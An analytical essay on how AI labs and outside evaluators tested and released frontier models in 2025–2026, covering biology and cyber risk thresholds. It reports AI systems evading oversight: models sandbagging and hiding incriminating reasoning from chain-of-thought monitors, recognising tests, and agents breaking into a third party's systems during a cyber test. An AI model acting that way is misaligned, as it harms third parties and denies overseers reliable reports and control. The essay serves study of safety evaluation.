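Outside evaluators have also benefited from automation. During the evaluation of GPT-5, an AI system reviewed the model's reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), this review caught many cases of cheating and helped establish that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered a list of questions about the model, which made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading.

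Experience with an earlier model can save time if the new one is similar. In November 2025 METR relied partly on its work on GPT-5 to assess GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model. It had already concluded that small improvements to GPT-5 were unlikely to pose certain serious risks, so it mainly had to check that the new model was such an improvement and that OpenAI had not changed its design, training incentives or access to tools in a risky way. Even then, METR's estimate of the time horizon ran from 75 to 350 minutes, which was acceptable only because METR thought the risk was low throughout that range.

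The same reasoning can justify testing a checkpoint instead of the final model. If a recent checkpoint scores far below a threshold and little training remains, also testing the final model may add almost no information. Relying on the checkpoint is riskier when its score is close to the threshold or the remaining training could add new abilities.

This defence is least convincing for o3. METR found that o3 was more capable than earlier trends had suggested, so experience with older models was a poor guide. Automation also does little to speed up human experts looking for unfamiliar problems, or advisers deciding what a surprising result means. By May 2026 Apollo had made tests of current models its second priority, after research into how deceptive behaviour might arise in future ones. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) explains that the tests "cannot tell us what the next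 generation of models will do".

### Outside evaluators in 2026

Outside evaluators still have no standard testing period. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* describes a limited window in March 2026 in which METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a range from 8.5 to 55 hours, and was reaching the limits of its method. It needed harder tasks, so a few more weeks with the same ones would not have solved this.

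Better access doesn't guarantee a clear answer either. OpenAI gave METR the final GPT-5.6 Sol model and its raw chain of thought, yet METR reported in June that the model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated certain runs. METR has since adopted harder tasks, on which public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure".

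Evaluators have therefore begun to ask for more access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) proposes that they work inside the companies with the same access as employees. According to Apollo, until recently evaluators often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. The complaint about o3 was nearly the opposite, but the two are compatible because a test of an early checkpoint can miss what later training adds, while a test of the final one comes too late to prevent harm during development. Apollo cites the Hugging Face incident as a problem that arose long before any final test could have caught it.

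On November 16, 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups for a first version of embedded evaluation. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes one of these agreements, under which six people from Apollo will spend four months at the company studying models during training, testing and internal use. At OpenAI's recent pace, four months would cover two or three numbered releases, so the team's schedule need not depend on any one launch date. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September.

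Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026), that auditors who share an office and social life with a company's staff find it harder to criticise them. He also thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, which would take far more qualified people than a short test does. Models may also respond differently to auditors. Researchers at the nonprofit laboratory Transluce found that models adapted their behaviour to the person they appeared to be talking to. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer AI company employees more cautiously, and the reasoning of newer models no longer showed that they had recognised the person.

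Companies can also limit what evaluators publish. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's posts on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic gave METR extensive access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and let it share its main conclusions about risk, but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could speed up other AI developers.

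## The biological-weapons threshold in 2025

Between May and August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released a model that might have reached the company's threshold for biological weapons. None of the companies could show that its model had reached the threshold, but all three added safeguards as a precaution. xAI released a model with similar biology scores that summer and published its safety results six weeks later.

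The companies wanted to know their models' uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with a model than without it. The table lists each step and the number of days since a rival's previous step.

| Date in 2025 | Step | Developer's conclusion on biology | Days since a rival's step |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 25 | OpenAI's system card for deep research | Below High, but close to it | |
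| May 22 | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4 | Threshold not ruled out | 86 |
| July 9 | xAI launches Grok 4 | None published | 48 |
| July 17 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT agent | Treated as High without definitive evidence | 8 |
| August 1 | Google releases Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Early-warning level reached, critical level not ruled out | 15 |
| August 7 | OpenAI releases GPT-5 | Treated as High, though still close to the threshold | 6 |
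| August 20 | xAI's model card for Grok 4 | Low overall risk with safeguards | 13 |

### Deep research, just below High

OpenAI's deep research tool uses an early version of o3 to search the web and write reports. The *Deep Research System Card* (2025) rated it Medium risk, one level below High. But OpenAI warned that several tests indicated its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats, and it expected them to cross that threshold soon.

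The tests were mainly exam questions, and the results varied by exam. Without its safety training, the model scored 62% on questions about fixing virology experiments, above the human average of 40%. On open-ended questions about faulty laboratory protocols, its best score was 28%, compared with 42% for the median expert. OpenAI's safeguards included removing dangerous material from the training data, teaching the model to refuse dangerous requests, and monitoring for misuse.

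At the time, OpenAI's rules allowed it to deploy a model only if the risk after safeguards was rated Medium or lower. The framework it adopted in April let it rate a model High and still release it with sufficient safeguards. The two rules might permit the same releases in practice, but the new one made it easier for OpenAI to admit that a model could be dangerous.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI published the system card weeks after launching the product. OpenAI said it had tested the model before the launch and had run further tests before offering it to more users.

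### Claude Opus 4 and the first use of ASL-3

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 in a controlled trial. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while the others could also use a Claude model without safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) reports that the internet group averaged 25% and the Opus 4 group 63%, an uplift of 2.53 times. The less capable Claude Sonnet 4 gave an uplift of 1.70 times.

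Anthropic had decided in advance that an uplift of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable, and that 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's measured uplift was below both thresholds, but the groups were small and each average had a margin of 13 points either way. Within those margins, the uplift could have been as low as 50/38, or 1.3, or as high as 76/12, or 6.3. That range includes both thresholds, so the trial could not establish whether the risk was acceptable.

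Other tests gave mixed results. Opus 4 scored 83% on one long virology task, above the 80% that Anthropic had set as a sign of reaching the threshold, and 72% on another. But it beat experts on only 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, short of the target of 27 and one fewer than the previous model. Every participant in the planning trial made critical errors.

Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out that a new model had reached the threshold, but it did rule out the need for ASL-4 safeguards, the tier above ASL-3. It announced the first use of ASL-3 on May 22, according to Crouse (2025) in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*. Claude Sonnet 4 stayed under the weaker ASL-2.

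Under ASL-3, Anthropic added classifiers to detect a narrow range of weapons-related information, along with more than 100 security controls against theft. One control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Because the weights are so large, copying them out at the limited speed would take a long time, which gives security staff a better chance of noticing.

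Anthropic called its use of ASL-3 safeguards for Opus 4 a precaution, but its policy required stronger safeguards for any model that it had not shown to be sufficiently far below a threshold. Anthropic could have delayed the release and run more tests to try to rule the threshold out. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had begun preparing ASL-3 before any model needed it. This allowed Anthropic to release Opus 4 without determining whether the model had reached the threshold. It also kept the option of removing the safeguards if later tests showed that the model did not need them.

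### Grok 4 and its late model card

xAI presented Grok 4 on July 9 in an hour-long demonstration. The day before, its chatbot had posted antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler", which the presenters did not mention, according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025). On July 17, Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reported that there was still no system card.

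xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated August 20, 42 days after the launch. In it, xAI named biology as its area of highest concern. On the text questions from a virology test, the consumer version of Grok 4 scored 71% and the version for developers 60%, while human experts averaged 22%. xAI nevertheless judged the overall risk low because of its safeguards. It had instructed the model to refuse dangerous requests and had put filters for biological and chemical weapons on all its products.

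xAI gave no date for the filters, so outsiders can't tell whether they were in place on launch day. It also reported no trials with human participants, and it did not say whether Grok 4 had reached a capability threshold.

### Three precautions in three weeks

On July 17, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web, run code and carry out tasks for a user. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says the company treated the agent as High in biology, but acknowledges that it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help novices. OpenAI reasoned that recent improvements might each look minor, but that several together could push a model over the threshold.

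The model's main advantage was finding and combining information. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave it ten difficult questions that required searching the scientific literature. It answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3. It did no better than earlier models on OpenAI's virology questions.

OpenAI also gave contractors without a biology background two one-hour quizzes and let them use ChatGPT agent for only one. With the model, average scores rose from 44.7% to 50.5% on one topic and fell from 37.8% to 36.9% on the other. OpenAI had designed the study to detect only large effects. It also tested a version of the product intended for release, whereas Anthropic had removed Claude's safeguards. OpenAI's safeguards may have held the scores down, so the small effect doesn't contradict Anthropic's result.

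Those safeguards covered everyone who used ChatGPT agent. A fast classifier picked out conversations about biology, and a reasoning model then decided whether each answer was safe to show. OpenAI could also ban users and, in extreme cases, notify the police. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, called the High classification a "significant step" in its report *Risky Business*.

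Fifteen days later, Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of Gemini that explores several lines of reasoning at once. Fifteen experts from inside and outside the company tested how much it would help an attacker with few resources. They estimated that it would help substantially more than web searches in some parts of the process. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) concluded that the model had reached the early-warning level, but that the company needed more study to decide whether it had reached the critical level.

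Google added filters, usage monitoring and penalties for abusive accounts. Its internal safety council reviewed the case for these safeguards before the launch. The outside testers had delivered only interim results by then and planned to continue testing.

OpenAI released GPT-5 six days later and again activated its High safeguards. It still described the model as on the cusp of the threshold, the phrase it had used in February. It treated GPT-5 as High mainly to be ready for more capable updates.

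On SecureBio's text-only virology questions, GPT-5 scored 46.0%, compared with 44.8% for o3 and 45.8% for Grok 4, both earlier models. These differences are smaller than the variation between repeated runs, yet OpenAI had released o3 in April without treating it as High. Grok 4 also scored much lower here than in xAI's own tests, perhaps because xAI ran the test differently. The labels companies gave their models that summer therefore reflect each company's policy more than any sudden jump in ability.

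### Whether one precaution led to another

Anthropic's decision may have set a standard. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within 71 days, acknowledged that they lacked proof, and added similar combinations of filters, monitoring and account bans. A company risks alarming customers when it calls its own model potentially dangerous, but that risk is easier to take after a rival has done the same and kept selling.

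But OpenAI and Google had been preparing for this before Anthropic acted. OpenAI was increasing its spending on safeguards in February, and it described the protections on ChatGPT agent as building on more than a year of work. In June, its executives said they expected some successors to o3 to reach High, according to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025). Google had published the first version of its framework, with its early-warning tests, in 2024. Both companies would probably have added most of these safeguards that summer anyway. Anthropic's example is more likely to have affected their willingness to act without proof, but no public document shows that it did.

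There is also a case that competition weakened safety, because all the companies released their models before anyone had measured how much the models helped people in practice. Anthropic acknowledged that it was unsure how uplift in a written exercise would translate to the real world, and it had funded longer studies to find out. The largest public laboratory trial began 35 days after Claude Opus 4 was released, and its results came out 272 days after the release. A company that waited for those results would have held its model back for about nine months while rivals sold theirs.

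Releasing a model early is easier to defend if its safeguards work whether or not the model is dangerous. The evidence that they do is encouraging but incomplete. The UK government's AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks, or general methods for getting round the safeguards, on early versions of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI fixed all seven before release and started a reward programme to find more. On a deliberately difficult set of conversations, ChatGPT agent's second-stage monitor caught 84% of the dangerous ones.

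The safeguards also had a commercial cost. About 35% of the conversations the monitor flagged in that difficult set were not dangerous, so scientists with legitimate questions would sometimes get no answer. OpenAI and Anthropic adopted the safeguards even though a biologist could switch to a rival with looser filters. This is evidence against the simplest version of the worry about racing, that competition stops companies from protecting their models.

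Grok 4 is better evidence for that worry. xAI launched it on schedule, one day after a public safety failure, without the safety report its rivals normally published. The company may have wanted to catch up, or its management may have cared less about safety reports. Other companies' precautions had not led xAI to match them by launch day, although it published a model card and described filters within two weeks of GPT-5's release. If xAI added the filters only after launch, anyone looking for the least protected model would have had several weeks to use one with biology scores close to o3's.

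### What later trials found

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on novices. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly gave about half of them access to the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The rest had only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants attempted five laboratory tasks that together stood in for the work of making a virus.

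The models made no significant difference to the main result. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 with internet access but no AI (6.6%). So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Even if ten people with AI had succeeded, twice as many as in the internet group, the difference would not have been statistically significant.

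The models look more useful when partial progress is counted. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In the cell-culture task, 68.8% of them kept cells alive, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. In an unplanned analysis combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI raised the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models often gave wrong answers on the hardest design task, and both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource.

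These results suggest that exam scores had exaggerated the danger from novices, because knowing the answer evidently did not give them the skill to carry out the procedure. A researcher who helped run the trial writes in a post for METR (2026) that o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialities.

Studies of tasks done on a computer have found much larger effects. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and sometimes did better than experts. Anthropic also ran written trials with PhD biologists and published the results in 2026. The biologists scored 0.64 with AI help and 0.37 without it, although none of their plans was fully workable.

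Trained biologists may pose a greater risk than novices because they already have the practical skills that beginners lacked in the laboratory. The 2025 thresholds mostly covered novices or people with basic training, so a reassuring result for those groups leaves the risk from trained biologists largely unmeasured.

In hindsight, the companies' precautions look somewhat stricter than the danger from novices required in mid-2025. That doesn't make them a mistake, because the companies had to decide before the evidence arrived, and the trial's upper estimate still allows for a sizeable effect.

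### The threshold in late 2026

The safeguards that began as precautions have become routine. In August 2026, a year after GPT-5's release, OpenAI was still treating new versions of GPT-5.6 as High capability in biology, and Anthropic continues to use ASL-3 safeguards.

Hong and colleagues found little uplift in their laboratory trial, but they tested models from mid-2025, and newer ones are considerably more capable. The finding may therefore no longer hold. Exam questions can't show whether it does, because models outscored experts on several of those tests in 2025.

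xAI has moved closer to its rivals. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April, includes an assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks under the company's own framework. Later in the year, xAI advertised the safeguards of Grok 4.6 using a test by the biology software company LatchBio, which measures whether models refuse disguised dangerous tasks and still complete ordinary research. Grok 4.6 was the only system to score above 50% on both, so every other model in the comparison failed at least half of one type of task.

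## OpenAI's cyber thresholds, from GPT-5 to GPT-6.2 Astra

In 13 months, OpenAI's models went from below its High threshold for cyberattacks to Critical, the more dangerous of its two levels. The company first treated a model as High on February 5, 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, 182 days after GPT-5. It released GPT-6 Astra, its first Critical model, 210 days later.

The evidence behind these ratings is more direct than in biology, because testers can give a model a copy of a real program and see whether it breaks in. To do so, the model has to find a vulnerability (a flaw an attacker could use) and write an exploit (working code that uses it). A vulnerability that the program's makers don't yet know about is called a zero-day.

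### Ratings by version

The table leaves out GPT-6.1 and the smaller variants. Models with "Codex" in their names are tuned for OpenAI's programming tool. In capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, a model must break into a practice system and retrieve hidden text.

| Version | Release date | Cyber rating | Main test results | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | Below High | CTF: 27% | High safeguards not required |
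| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 19, 2025 | Below High | CTF: 76% | Isolated workspace with limited network access |
| GPT-5.2 | December 11, 2025 | Below High | CTF, later comparison: 67.7% | High safeguards not required |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | December 18, 2025 | Below High | CTF, later comparison: 67.4% | Invitation-only pilot for vetted security professionals |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 5, 2026 | Treated as High | CTF, later comparison: 77.6% | Trusted-access programme; risky requests sent to a weaker model |
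| GPT-5.4 | March 5, 2026 | Treated as High | – | High safeguards extended to a general-purpose model |
| GPT-5.5 | April 23, 2026 | High | Cyber variant beat Claude Opus 4.7 on CyberGym | Trusted access widened to government and finance |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 9, 2026 | High | 34 of 226 FrontierCyber challenges; never solved Zero Energy | Classifiers that read the model's internal activity |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 3, 2026 | Critical | 86 of 226 FrontierCyber challenges; solved Zero Energy in all 11 completed runs | Stronger refusals; monitoring for unauthorised actions by the model |
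| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 17, 2026 | Critical | Solved Zero Energy in all 12 runs | Adjusted refusals; protection against copying by rivals |

No single test covers all ten versions, because OpenAI kept replacing tests that had become too easy. By the time it published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it had retired the CTF challenges. OpenAI published two of the CTF scores in December 2025 and the other three in February 2026. The two sets can't be combined because they probably used different challenges or settings. Otherwise, GPT-5.2 would have been worse than the model before it.

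The steepest rise was between GPT-5, which solved 27% of the challenges in August, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which solved 76% in November. OpenAI still rated the newer model below High, but in December, one day before releasing GPT-5.2, the company announced that it would plan as though each new model could reach that level.

### The code red and GPT-5.2

When Sam Altman sent OpenAI's staff the "code red" memo, the company faced new competition from Claude Opus 4.5 as well as Gemini 3 Pro. Anthropic had released Opus 4.5 a week earlier, on November 24, 2025. Altman postponed work on advertising, agents for shopping and health, and a personal assistant called Pulse so that more people could work on improving ChatGPT.

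The Verge reported on December 5 that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.2 later that month but had moved the release up because of pressure from Google. OpenAI released the model on December 11. The Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that some employees had asked for more time to improve the model and that executives had overruled them.

The evidence of a release race is stronger for GPT-5.2 than for GPT-4o or o3, because journalists reported the original plan, a rival as the reason for changing it, and objections from staff. However, the sources for the original plan were anonymous, and Fidji Simo denied that the code red determined the week of release. The change was also small. Even if OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.2 on the last day of December, it moved the release forward by only 20 days.

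It is less clear that safety suffered. The employees reportedly wanted to improve the model, which may have had nothing to do with safety tests, and neither outlet reported that OpenAI had dropped any. OpenAI rated GPT-5.2 below its High threshold for cyber capability, and gave GPT-5.2-Codex the same rating a week later. Competition seems to have brought the December release forward, but OpenAI's framework required no special cyber safeguards for that model.

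### Two launches on February 5, 2026

OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.3-Codex, did need them. OpenAI released it on February 5, 2026, within minutes of Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4.6. TechCrunch reported that both companies had planned to launch at 10 a.m. Pacific time and that Anthropic then moved its launch forward by 15 minutes.

The two companies are unlikely to have picked the same hour by chance, but a quarter of an hour can't have made either company skip a safety test. Showing that the rivalry affected preparation would require knowing when each company chose the day and what it had planned to finish by then, which neither has published.

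OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity, though it acknowledged having no definitive evidence that the model could automate a cyberattack from start to finish. It had reasoned the same way about biology when it released ChatGPT agent. But GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI had trained directly to find software vulnerabilities, which gave more reason than usual to expect a change. OpenAI later confirmed that its first High cyber model dated from February.

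OpenAI held back access through its API, the interface that lets developers build the model into their own software. It rerouted risky-looking requests to GPT-5.2 and started a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber, which gave security professionals fuller use of the model after they verified their identity. Anthropic offered Opus 4.6 to developers on the first day, so OpenAI accepted a commercial disadvantage against a direct rival on a day when both were competing for attention.

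Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 had reached the top of its existing cyber tests, but the company had no cyber threshold for the model to cross. Only OpenAI's announcement included a cyber warning, but that doesn't mean Opus 4.6 was less capable of hacking.

### The Midas Project's complaint

Within a week, the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' promises, accused OpenAI of breaching its safety framework with GPT-5.3-Codex. It argued that the breach also violated SB 53, a California law that has required large developers to publish and follow a safety framework since January 2026. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with fines of up to $1 million per violation.

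The complaint was about misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring safeguards against both misalignment and misuse by hackers for a model with High cyber ability. It said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards.

OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous. It read the framework as requiring these safeguards only for a model that combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. The company concluded from proxy tests and the judgment of its own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked such autonomy. A spokesperson told Fortune that OpenAI was confident it had complied with SB 53.

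OpenAI explained this reading in the system card, on the day of release, and had no definitive test of the ability on which its argument depended. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that OpenAI could have updated the framework beforehand. OpenAI may always have read the framework this way, but a rule gives outsiders little assurance if the company can interpret it at the moment it becomes inconvenient.

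The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating, so the complaint did not settle the legal question. It also did not show whether competition influenced OpenAI's interpretation. Accepting the stricter reading would have forced OpenAI to postpone its launch while Anthropic went ahead, which gave it a reason to prefer the lenient one. Nobody has published evidence that OpenAI's leaders weighed this.

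Later events supported the Midas Project's concern about safety, whatever the merits of its legal claim. In the Hugging Face incident in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into a third party's systems while taking a cyber test called ExploitGym. The agents used GPT-5.6 Sol and a second, unreleased model. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI learned of the break-in only a week later and has since deactivated the unreleased model.

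### Four versions at High

OpenAI released three more numbered versions between GPT-5.3-Codex and Astra, all at the High cyber threshold. GPT-5.4 was its first general-purpose model with High cyber safeguards, according to ai-productivity.pages.dev's *GPT-5.4 System Card*. This extended the safeguards beyond programmers to a much wider set of users.

OpenAI then began to offer separate versions for defenders. *OpenAI Releases GPT-5.5-Cyber and Expands TAC Program* (2026) reports that in the spring the company released GPT-5.5-Cyber, also rated it High, and opened its trusted-access programme to government agencies, the financial sector, and companies that provide security for local hospitals, schools and water suppliers. OpenAI added activation classifiers for GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out after a limited preview. These classifiers monitor patterns inside the model as it writes and can pause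 an answer while a second system checks it.

The label stayed the same for about seven months while the models and their safeguards changed. OpenAI says it strengthened the safeguards with each launch. This is a fair argument for frequent releases, since the company learned something from each one about how people tried to get round its protections. But the safeguards were mainly aimed at malicious users, and they did not stop the Hugging Face break-in because OpenAI was running the models internally without them. The company later tested its production safeguards against the same behaviour and concluded that they would have prevented the incident.

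### The evidence for Critical

A model reaches Critical in cyber if it meets either of the framework's two conditions. The first concerns finding and exploiting zero-days in many hardened systems (those with strong added protections), and the second, carrying out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal.

OpenAI first ran automated tests on Astra. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. OpenAI distrusted the result because the flaws might have been in Astra's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then exploited a different one from memory.

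The company therefore built a second version from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far less text. It also discovered two zero-days unknown to the testers. These two discoveries are stronger evidence than the perfect score, because the model can't have memorised flaws that nobody had found.

Astra scored lower on other tests. It solved 42.4% of ExploitGym, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. On a new internal test of the kinds of software OpenAI uses to contain its models, Astra broke 10 of 22 targets, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke one.

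OpenAI's security experts also gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and of an operating system, and told it to break into each. They supervised the work for safety but offered no ideas. Astra had a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The experts then noticed that their copy lacked some of the protections in the public version, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack, which took another 12 hours. Astra broke into the operating system in less than 12 hours.

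Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, reached a more mixed result. On its FrontierCyber test of real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, or 38%, compared with 15% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* breaks this down by difficulty:

| FrontierCyber level | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
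| Elite | 0% | 0% |

There were only seven Elite challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The first condition requires success against many hardened systems. OpenAI's browser and operating-system trials did use hardened targets, but only a few. Whether Astra met the condition therefore depends on how far one is willing to generalise from a few impressive cases, and OpenAI made the cautious choice to generalise.

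### The British institute's result

Three months later, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) produced stronger evidence on the second condition. It had spent five months working with the security firm SpecterOps to build Zero Energy, a simulation of a well-defended company network. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, Zero Energy had no weak route planted for models to find. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

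AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 runs that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A model with a 75% success rate would have only about a 3% chance of succeeding in 12 runs out of 12, so luck is unlikely to explain GPT-6.2 Astra's result.

The institute also saw behaviour that it had not seen in its simulations before. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. Henry de Zoete, who runs the institute, wrote that he and his colleagues had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". ("Range" is the security industry's word for a practice network.)

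The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, so a member of the public could not easily repeat the attack. No defenders were watching the network, whereas a real company's security team might notice an intruder during the many hours an attack took. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than intended. These advantages make it hard to say how the models would do against a real company, but they matter less for comparing versions if GPT-5.6 Sol had the same advantages and still failed.

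AISI concluded that the result supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. The result also supports the view that the step from High to Critical reflected a real change in ability, since an outside group found a clear difference between two models that OpenAI had released 56 days apart. The biology labels of 2025, by contrast, depended heavily on each company's policy, and models on either side of the line had nearly the same scores.

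The institute has tested only OpenAI's models on Zero Energy, but expects to test other companies' models too. Until it does, nobody can use this network to tell whether OpenAI's rivals have models, labeled or not, that are as dangerous as Astra.

### What the framework requires at Critical

OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for a Critical model during development as well as before release. The April 2025 version also required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

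OpenAI slowed its work on Astra in the summer of 2026 but did not stop all of it. After the Hugging Face incident, it paused training for two weeks, then continued on a smaller scale under stricter controls. After August 7, when it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, OpenAI still allowed internal work with Astra if the work met the new security requirements. It restarted a large training run for future versions on August 28, four days before it concluded that Astra was Critical.

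It is debatable whether this was the halt the framework described. OpenAI could argue that the halt applied only to a model it had found to be Critical, and that it had written the necessary standards by the time it made that finding. A critic could answer that a company controls when it makes a finding. The order of events suited OpenAI, since Astra was in the "not ruled out" category during its riskiest weeks and its safeguards were ready when the label changed. But the company tightened its controls as soon as it had doubts, as one would want.

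Under its new internal rules, OpenAI encrypted saved versions of Astra, restricted access to them, and tested the model on isolated systems. Monitors tracked what each copy of Astra did whenever it used tools, and alerted staff who could shut the work down. New versions had to pass an alignment test before OpenAI's employees could use them, and even then their use was restricted at first.

Astra's Critical rating raised the standard that OpenAI had to meet to release it. The company had to show that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm, both from malicious users and from the model acting on its own. The Midas Project had raised the second danger in February. OpenAI itself judged whether it had met the standard. It wrote an internal report on the safeguards, the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and the company's leaders decided. The public received a summary.

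OpenAI released Astra two days after the announcement that it was rated Critical. Outsiders had known since August 7 that the rating was possible, so they had 27 days' warning in all, but they got the system card only at launch.

### The terms of release for the GPT-6 models

OpenAI gave users different levels of access to Astra's abilities. The version with ordinary safeguards could help with defensive work, such as checking code for flaws, but OpenAI blocked it from writing exploits. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported before the launch that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced features. Vetted defenders were to get access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

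The model was the same in each case, but what a user could get it to do was not:

| Task | Astra with ordinary safeguards | Astra with Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Writing an exploit to prove that a flaw is real | 2.4% completed | 92% completed |
| Simulated attacks to test a system's defences | 7.4% completed | 76.9% completed |

Even under Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of requests in a broader test that included cyber tasks outside the programme's purpose. On November 5, OpenAI introduced another model for security researchers. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes it as trained to stay within the scope its users set. The public got Astra on September 3, but its most dangerous abilities reached people outside the company gradually over the following months.

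These terms work only as well as the barriers between the tiers. On OpenAI's set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals), Astra refused 91.5% of cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but Astra still failed to refuse about one request in twelve. OpenAI relies on further layers to catch those, including the activation classifiers and stricter refusals for accounts it considers high-risk. An attacker would have to get past every layer, probably many times, to assemble a serious attack.

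OpenAI added a monitor to guard against Astra acting on its own. It reads the model's chain of thought and actions, and can stop a task. The company had built the monitor for internal use, and extending it to customers took significant computing power. The monitor sometimes interrupts legitimate work, which is a competitive disadvantage because users can switch to a rival. Because it runs alongside the task, Astra can do some damage before being stopped.

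Astra's test results gave some grounds for confidence. OpenAI recreated the situation behind the Hugging Face incident, giving models the hardest ExploitGym tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. But OpenAI later added to the system card that a lack of observed failures does not show that a model is reliable in other settings, partly because models can recognise tests.

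The monitor's dependence on the chain of thought is a more serious weakness. OpenAI found that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, and less likely to write down anything incriminating. When testers told it to underperform on purpose without being caught, it succeeded. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that these were adversarial tests and that Astra broke safety rules less often than its predecessor overall. Even so, the company was relying on a safeguard that was becoming less dependable as its models improved.

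GPT-6.2 continued that trend. GPT-6.2 Astra evaded monitoring of its reasoning better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests and showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, according to the system card quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Both GPT-6.2 models had also become easier to jailbreak during development, and OpenAI tightened their refusals in response. Mowshowitz credits the company with reporting this plainly but expects that its monitoring of the models' reasoning will soon have little value where it matters most.

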